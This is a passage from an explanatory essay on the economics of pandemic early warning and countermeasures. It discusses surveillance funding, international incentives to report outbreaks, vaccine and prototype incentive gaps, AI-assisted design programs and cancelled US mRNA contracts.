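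The comparison makes a good case for publishing the data, but collecting them would still take public money. Biosurveillance companies also have less reason than weather companies to expect paying customers. A weather company can check its forecast the next day and sell a new one every morning, while new pandemic viruses appear so rarely that a company might wait decades to prove that its detector works. A company could build a business on forecasts of flu and other seasonal diseases, which would sell more regularly, while watching for something new. In Grimm's IFP essay, though, the Defense Department's innovation unit pays several organizations to develop the detection software, which suggests that the market wouldn't do it unaided at first.

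The data would also have to be good enough to use. Grimm's earlier brief criticizes the CDC for leaving out details such as the airport where a flight began. Data without a location wouldn't help forecasters much. Officials leave these details out because they fear that people will discriminate against travelers from certain places. That fear is reasonable, and countries have the same worry about reporting their own outbreaks.

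### Why governments also do too little

A government can tax everyone in its own country who benefits from surveillance, but it can't tax the foreigners who benefit too. It is therefore likely to spend too little on surveillance, like the cloud company that ignored what smaller users would gain from more testing.

Reporting an outbreak can also be expensive. Suppose a government finds a cluster of cases that has a 10 percent chance of being the start of an epidemic. Reporting it immediately will cost the country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. If the epidemic is real, the early report will save the country $5 billion and the rest of the world $100 billion. The country's expected saving is only $500 million, so it does better to wait for more evidence, even though an immediate report would save the rest of the world $10 billion on average. A payment of a little more than $1.5 billion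 would change the decision. Without a payment, the country may also prefer not to test, because then it would have nothing to report.

Countries can be penalized for reporting an outbreak. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2, and within days the US, Britain and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. International rules require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about potential emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them, but the WHO can't fine a country that fails to report or compensate one that does.

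Gaps in poor countries' surveillance reduce warning time everywhere. *Global solidarity in genomic surveillance improves early detection of acute respiratory virus* (2026), in *Nature Communications*, modeled a minimum capacity of two virus sequences a week for every million people, with sequencing at least every two weeks. This minimum could bring the first detection of a new respiratory virus or variant forward by weeks to months compared with the world's efforts during COVID-19, even with far fewer sequences in total. Every country could gain more time between the first detection anywhere and its own first case. Countries that already sequence a lot can't get the same benefit by expanding only their own programs.

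At a minimum, a country of 50 million people would sequence 100 viruses a week, and the whole world about 850,000 a year. At an assumed $100 per virus, sequencing worldwide would cost only $85 million a year, although countries without laboratories would have to spend much more to build and staff them. A rich country could therefore gain by paying for another country's laboratory, much as the stronger party in a weakest-link system can gain by helping the weaker one.

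### Sequences as something to trade

Countries also disagree about who may use the sequences. GenBank, a US government database, lets anyone download its contents, which makes them a public good. GISAID, where laboratories around the world shared millions of COVID-19 sequences, is also free, but users have to identify themselves and accept conditions, such as crediting the laboratories that supplied the data. These requirements make it closer to a club good.

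GISAID began in 2008, after a dispute over bird flu samples. Indonesia had stopped sending them abroad because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Open access had given Indonesia little in return for information that was valuable to everyone else.

The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 would turn such disputes into a trade. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, including a donation of at least 10 percent of production. The exchange is not yet in force. The agreement can't open for signature until members adopt an annex with the details of the exchange, and 60 countries then have to ratify it. The US left the WHO in January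 2026, so it wouldn't be bound by the agreement.

A trade gives poorer countries a reason to sequence that open access alone doesn't. But a government that withholds a sequence while it bargains can delay everyone's warning by days, so the terms are much more useful if countries settle them before an outbreak. Even inside the US, where no such bargain is involved, data don't always reach the people who need them. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport results didn't routinely go to the nearest city.

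### What the US is paying

The CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. The money paid for about 1,500 sampling sites, which covered about 45 percent of the population. Adalja and colleagues put the total at about $155 million for fiscal 2026 and $70 million in the president's request for 2027.

Within that smaller total, the administration wants to spend more on finding unknown pathogens. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* asks for an extra $45 million for Biothreat Radar, a program that would combine metagenomic sequencing with AI analysis. Of that increase, $22 million would go to the traveler program and $23 million to Advanced Molecular Detection, which supports sequencing in public health laboratories. (Advanced Molecular Detection's whole budget would be $66 million, but that includes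 training and other work, so it isn't directly comparable with the $70 million total.) The $45 million is a little over half of the $80 million in Grimm's plan.

More than a million air passengers had volunteered for the traveler program by January 2026. In June 2025 it detected the world's first known case of a new variant of H3N2 influenza.

The House Appropriations Committee supported the full request for Biothreat Radar. The Senate committee did not release its health spending bill until November, seven weeks after the fiscal year began (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final amount.

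The national wastewater network has less secure support. The federal government put more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief money into it between 2021 and 2024. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February that a new spending law seemed to have averted a crisis. But in May a senior CDC official told the Washington Examiner that the network was running on a dwindling supply of unspent pandemic money. Congress had still not given it a regular budget of its own. The later report is probably more reliable because its source knows the accounts.

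The network has supporters in both parties, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has promised to help expand it. Congress paid for it readily while people were dying of COVID-19. The difficulty seems to be that in a quiet year, legislators can't point to an outbreak that an early warning prevented.

### Private money with a public cushion

The Milken Institute, a US think tank, wants private investors to help fund early warning. It cites a 2022 estimate by the World Bank and the WHO that the world needs $13.3 billion a year for surveillance and early warning, of which about $4.1 billion is unfunded. Private investors have stayed away because the returns are uncertain and nobody has shown that the business model works.

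Its first proposal is a venture philanthropy fund, in which donors would back risky new tests, data sources and analytical tools. Its second is a blended fund to build laboratories and data systems, in which $500 million from development banks and major philanthropies would absorb the first losses. If private investors added $1.5 billion and the fund's projects lost $400 million, the development banks and philanthropies would bear the whole loss and the private investors would get their money back.

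But most investors want a return as well as their money back, and that return has to come from someone who pays for the service. A laboratory that sells diagnoses can provide one, and its equipment can also be used for surveillance. If the only product is a public warning, the return has to come from a government or a donor, and the fund is effectively a loan to that payer. The Milken Institute says only that blended finance could make "parts of a public good financeable." A single $500 million contribution is small beside an annual gap of $4.1 billion.

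The proposals are more persuasive where they reward people for sharing information. In Kenya, for example, clinics and small farmers could receive cheap loans and mobile data in return for reporting disease. A farmer who reports a sick animal may lose income, just as a country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, and these rewards would offset some of the farmer's loss.

### Somebody has to act on the warning

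An alarm is of little use if officials don't know how to respond to it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes how a contractor found fragments of SARS-CoV-2 and apparently synthetic genetic material in US wastewater in 2025. The contractor couldn't rule out something malicious, and its highly technical report reached health officials just before a holiday weekend. Experts needed several days to establish that the sequence was a contaminant from the laboratory.

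Most alarms will be false because new threats are rare. If a system raises one false alarm a week and a dangerous new pathogen appears once a decade, officials will investigate about 520 false alarms for each real one. At $50,000 per investigation, this would cost $26 million, far less than a pandemic. The greater danger is that officials will ignore the real alarm after hundreds of false ones. False positives from BioWatch, an older US program that monitors for biological attacks, eroded the trust of state and local health officials.

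The Johns Hopkins paper recommends that health departments decide in advance how worrying each type of finding is, who must be told and who has the authority to act. AI can help sort the findings, but a local official still has to decide whether to close a school or warn hospitals. PulseNet, a US network that traces food poisoning, introduced genetic sequencing in stages and trained local staff as it did so. The CDC estimates that PulseNet prevents 270,000 illnesses a year and saves about $70 for every dollar spent.

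The 2027 budget request would weaken this part of the system. According to NACCHO, which represents local health departments, it would cut emergency preparedness agreements with state and local authorities by $385 million, to $350 million. The cut is more than eight times the proposed increase for Biothreat Radar, and would fall on many of the departments that have to respond when the program detects a threat.

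## Are pre-built countermeasures private goods?

A warning about a biological threat is of little use without countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. Each dose or mask is a private good, even if it also protects others by slowing the spread of disease.

Before a clinic can give anyone a dose, somebody has to design the product, test it and build a factory. Doing this before the threat appears creates readiness, which may go unused for decades. Although patients buy doses, hardly anyone pays for readiness. Its parts are also not all the same kind of good.

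### A dose and the ability to make it

| | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the holder exclude others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published design data | No | No | Public good |
| Test results for a prototype | No | Yes, while they are secret or patented | Club good, then public good |
| A standby production line | Yes, once several countries want it | Yes | Private good |
| A dose, a course of drugs or a mask | Yes | Yes | Private good |
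| Cleaned air in an office | No | Yes, at the door | Club good |

Design and testing come closest to a public good. Several COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's and Pfizer's, used a method of stabilizing the virus's spike protein that researchers had worked out on the related MERS virus. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues call vaccine research with such broad uses a global public good and warn that countries can free ride on it.

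However, they class manufacturing capacity as a "rivalrous private good," because a line filling one order can't fill another. Reserving capacity can therefore hurt other countries, while adding capacity helps them. Suppose the world's factories make 100 million courses of a vaccine a month, and four countries need 100 million each. If one country reserves the first month's output, the other three get nothing that month and don't all have their courses until the end of the fourth. If it instead pays to double the number of lines, the new lines supply it in the first month and then serve the others, which all have their courses by the end of the second.

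Countermeasures can be scarce when an attack comes, even if a dose has no externality. Anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so a course of antibiotics protects only the patient who takes it. Demand arrives only after an attack, because few people would buy a course in advance for something that will probably never happen. Free riding can't explain this, because nobody else benefits from the purchase.

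### Why companies wait for the threat

A company that builds a countermeasure against a particular threat in advance may never sell it. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) puts the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 percent a year, well below the 3.2 percent implied by the Milken Institute's figure. Even at 3.2 percent, the average wait is 31 years, and the next pandemic may come from a different virus. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so it may expire before the product has a market.

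If the threat does come, governments and the public resist high prices. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine producers received $6 to $40 a course, according to *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). Few deals rewarded speed. A company with an order for 300 million courses at $20 each collects $6 billion whether it builds one production line and takes three years or builds three and takes one year. Building one line is cheaper. Makers of glass vials and other supplies also face resistance to high prices. A brief price increase might justify building extra capacity that will later stand idle, but public pressure can prevent the increase.

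Some products have only one likely buyer, a government. Once a company has spent $200 million on a smallpox drug, the government can offer a price that barely covers the cost of making the pills, and the company does better to accept than to sell nothing. A company that foresees this won't start development without a contract.

Test results also help competitors. If one company's trial shows that a certain viral protein triggers strong immunity, others can design vaccines around that protein without paying for the trials that ruled out the alternatives. Rivals can learn from these results even where patents stop them from making close copies.

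Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder have analyzed a further disadvantage of vaccines, which is that selling a treatment can be more profitable than selling prevention. For example, a disease might threaten 1,000 people who would each pay $10,000 to be cured. Of these, 900 have a 5 percent chance of catching it and 100 have a 50 percent chance. On average 95 fall ill, so the seller of a cure earns $950,000. The seller of a vaccine has to set a price before anyone is ill. At $500 everybody buys, and at $5,000 only the high-risk group does. Either way the seller earns $500,000, even though the vaccine is fully effective.

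### A $200 million prototype

All these problems reduce what a company can expect to earn. Suppose a tested prototype costs $200 million and has a 5 percent chance of being needed. If the threat comes, the prototype earns the company $1 billion and saves society $50 billion.

The firm expects to earn 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million. The prototype costs $200 million, so the firm declines. Society expects to save 5 percent of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is 12.5 times the cost.

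To break even, the firm would need either a 20 percent chance that the threat comes or $4 billion in earnings when it does. That $4 billion would be only 8 percent of what society saves. The usual remedy is therefore a government commitment to buy the product at a price that makes development worthwhile.

The example assumes that the prototype works. Glennerster and colleagues cite a 70 percent failure rate for vaccine programs in clinical trials. If the $200 million buys only a 30 percent chance of a working product, the expected value is $15 million to the firm and $750 million to society. The investment is still worth to society almost four times what it costs, but it is even less attractive to the firm.

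### How large was the gap for COVID-19 vaccines?

In the example, society gains 50 times what the firm earns. Castillo and colleagues estimated in early 2021 that factories able to make 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year were worth $17.4 trillion to the world. That is about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity, or 145 times the highest price paid for a course.

The average value of a course overstates the case for building more capacity, because the first doses can go to the people in most danger. The first billion courses of yearly capacity were worth $10.5 trillion, but the third billion added only $2.4 trillion. The value of the next production line is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to expand. Another billion courses of capacity would have been worth $576 a course if opened in July 2021 and $989 if opened in April. These values are between 14 and 165 times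 the prices paid, so a ratio of 50 is plausible.

The estimates assume that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month. This is twice the loss of output projected by the International Monetary Fund, to allow for damage to health and education. The estimates also count benefits over 24 months. A line's revenue from two years of production might be twice as high as the comparison suggests, which would halve the ratios. A ratio of 50 would still be within the range.

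Low prices explain only part of the gap. Costa-Font, Rudisill and colleagues, in *Social v market value*, estimated that people in the US, UK, Spain and Italy were willing to pay $100 to $200 for a vaccine in July 2020. Companies that could charge that much would have earned several times more, but still far less than $576. The rest of the gap probably consists largely of benefits to other people, such as reopened schools and businesses. (The comparison is rough, because the survey covers four fairly rich countries and the $576 is a world average.)

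### Does preparing in advance pay?

Those figures describe a pandemic that had already started. A government that prepares in advance also has to allow for the chance that no pandemic occurs for decades.

Glennerster and colleagues modeled a worldwide program that would spend $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year after that on vaccine production lines and supplies. With some further building during a pandemic, the world could make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its population in six months. They compared this program with waiting until a pandemic begins and then building as fast as possible.

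With the program, the world reaches its vaccination target about seven months earlier and gains an average of more than $500 billion. The program's extra cost is only $27 billion in the model, because companies rent the lines between pandemics and because the world does less last-minute building, which is expensive. Each extra dollar prevents about $20 of losses, compared with $12.50 in the prototype example.

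The estimated gain stayed above $288 billion when Glennerster and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, for example by halving the chance of an epidemic. Their model values a life at $1.3 million and discounts future benefits by 4 percent a year. Changing several assumptions at once could reduce the gain further. The cost figures come partly from news reports and interviews.

The US would gain $61 billion, or $183 a person, by building a reserve of countermeasures for its own population alone. Like the cloud company that pays for a software fix others use for free, it has reason to pay even if other countries benefit without contributing. Free riding therefore can't fully explain why the US hasn't built one.

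The model also depends on the standby factories working. During COVID-19, Emergent BioSolutions, which was under contract to keep capacity in reserve, failed to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as planned because of contamination. Glennerster and colleagues recommend letting companies use reserve lines for other vaccines between pandemics. A line in regular use is easier to trust, and its customers cover some of the cost.

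### Who buys in an ordinary year?

Ordinary customers can pay for a good deal of readiness if the same product is useful before the emergency.

| Countermeasure | Buyers in an ordinary year | What they are likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and indoor air cleaning | Employers and building owners | Large reserves, and places where visitors get most of the benefit |
| Broad antivirals and vaccines against seasonal disease | Patients and their insurers | Spare capacity, and diseases of people who can't pay |
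| Products for engineered or unknown pathogens | Almost only governments | Nearly everything, if governments don't buy |

Air cleaning has the best prospects of being bought privately. Suppose a system for an office of 200 people costs $20,000 a year and prevents half a sick day per worker, and a sick day costs the employer $300. The employer saves $30,000 in sick days, so it buys the system even if it ignores pandemics, and the system is already running when a new virus arrives. A shop has less reason to buy one, because most of the people it protects are customers, and the shop doesn't pay for their sick days. A landlord gains only if tenants will pay more rent for cleaner air.

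Masks can be stockpiled before anyone knows which airborne pathogen will come next. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite a trial in Bangladesh in which free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by over 11 percent, even though many people didn't wear them. Hospitals buy masks all year, but a hospital that stocks enough for an ordinary month will run out quickly in a pandemic. Extra stock takes up space and eventually expires.

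Making seasonal vaccines keeps factories in use. CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* reports a US decision from August 2026 that could help do this. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that teach the body to recognize a virus. A company that makes mRNA flu shots every year keeps trained staff and working equipment, which it can switch to a new virus more easily than a company that grows its vaccine in eggs. People who buy flu shots thus pay for some pandemic readiness. But a factory can't always stop making its usual vaccine during a pandemic. Very few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to COVID-19 vaccines, because children still needed the old ones.

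Demand from patients is weaker when the patients are poor. Dengue makes millions of people ill each year, mostly in tropical countries, yet no approved drug works broadly against its virus family. The US government is offering prizes for such drugs through BARDA, its agency for developing medical countermeasures. According to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026), the competition has grown from $100 million to $150 million, and nine teams will get $2.5 million each for early research. The target viruses include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya. A successful drug would also be useful against a new relative of these viruses.

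A pathogen that doesn't yet exist has no patients. BARDA has $1.8 billion for fiscal 2026, and the national stockpile of drugs and supplies has $750 million. In July, federal health agencies proposed spending $53.3 billion on all kinds of health emergencies over the next three years, compared with about $20 billion if budgets stay flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Agencies have an interest in asking for more, so their request is weak evidence of the right amount. But private customers are unlikely to cover any shortfall.

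### What AI makes cheaper

AI can make countermeasures cheaper to design, but some are already quick to design. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine in hours or days, according to KIVI-TV's *After HHS walks away from mRNA vaccine research, Moderna finds $54M lifeline*. Making enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's people still took about two years from the detection of COVID-19, and most of that time went into expanding production after approval. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) likewise says that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems.

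If design accounts for $40 million of the prototype's $200 million cost and AI makes design free, the firm still has to spend $160 million to earn an expected $50 million. The total cost would have to fall by three quarters before the firm would go ahead.

AI could matter more by finding designs that are more likely to pass their trials. Raising the success rate from 30 to 60 percent would cut the average number of candidates a developer has to test for each success from 3.3 to 1.7, and would halve the cost of trials per success.

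The chance that at least one candidate succeeds also depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Glennerster, Che and colleagues consider six COVID-19 vaccines that were in late trials by August 2020. The four with the best individual prospects had a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Replacing one of the four with a less promising vaccine of a different type raised the chance to 66 percent. AI can propose many candidates cheaply, but if they all come from one model, the same errors may affect all of them.

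The greatest savings are likely where nobody yet has a good design. *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine* (Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single vaccine against all variants of COVID-19 would be worth $1.5 trillion to $2.6 trillion more to Americans than a series of boosters for particular variants. An AI system that helped find a universal vaccine would remove an obstacle, though the developer would still need to pay for trials.

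AI may also increase the need for countermeasures. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and AI researchers have repeatedly warned about biological weapons made with AI. If the chance of needing the prototype doubles to 10 percent, the firm expects to earn $100 million and still declines, while the expected loss to society from its decision doubles to $5 billion.

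### Donated AI and new companies

OpenAI is supporting some of the design work by giving vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists vaccines and other medical countermeasures among eligible projects, along with disease modeling and measures that don't involve drugs.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI names several early partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is examining how the model can help identify better candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes for possible drugs. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic threats, also gets access. CEPI wants the world to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

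These are mostly plans, so it is too early to judge the program by its results. Access to the model is a club good, but what the partners produce with it will be a public good if they publish it and a club good if they patent it or keep it secret. The gift also does not cover the most expensive steps. A laboratory with a promising drug design still needs money for animal studies, clinical trials and a factory.

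Another partner, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, helps companies that make DNA to order detect dangerous requests, including requests for new designs that don't match a known pathogen. These companies might pay for this screening because they want to avoid blame for an attack. But most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be infected, so the companies may buy less screening than would be best for everyone.

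Investors have backed other new biodefense companies. Valthos announced $30 million in funding in October 2025, and Red Queen Bio announced $15 million the next month. OpenAI invested in both. Neither sum would pay for the $200 million prototype. Investors will also eventually want revenue, which for products aimed at engineered pathogens will have to come mainly from governments.

### Cancelled contracts

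The US government has withdrawn from some of this work. It awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and added $590 million in January 2025 for late-stage trials and other vaccines. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that the cancellation came as Moderna announced good early results from a trial with 300 healthy adults.

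In December 2025, CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial, about 7 percent of the two US awards combined. In return, Moderna will reserve 20 percent of its production capacity for poorer countries and charge them affordable prices in a pandemic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Moderna secures up to US$54.3 million funding for bird flu vaccine* (2025). The trial began in 2026 and aims to enroll about 4,000 adults in the US and UK, BioPharma Dive reports. Work on the vaccine continued after it lost its main funder, but the market didn't replace the state, because CEPI is a partnership of governments, companies and charities.

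A broader withdrawal came in August 2025, when the health department (HHS) announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It allowed some contracts in their final stages to finish but ruled out new mRNA projects. Kennedy, the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." HHS said it would move the money to other types of vaccine, including those made from whole viruses.

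Kennedy's argument has some basis, because COVID-19 vaccines didn't prevent transmission for as long as health officials had hoped. But Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an estimate that these vaccines, including non-mRNA types, prevented over 14 million deaths in their first year. Speed is also a major part of the case for using mRNA in a pandemic, and Kennedy's criticism doesn't address it. Michael Osterholm, who directs the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, told its news service, CIDRAP, that the decision was among the worst in 50 years of preparedness work.

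Cancellations can also make future commitments less effective. Suppose a government promises the maker of the $200 million prototype $4 billion if the threat comes, just enough to break even. If the company sees a one in four chance that a later government will cancel and pay nothing, its expected earnings fall from $200 million to $150 million, and it declines again. To persuade it, the government would have to promise about $5.3 billion or pay more of the cost in advance.

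Basic research may be losing support too. In early 2026 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Staff expected the institute to give such work lower priority. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget supports research on dangerous pathogens and other emerging threats. CEPI could partly replace the money for a vaccine that was ready for a large trial. Another funder will be harder to find for research that has no product yet and whose results any company can use.
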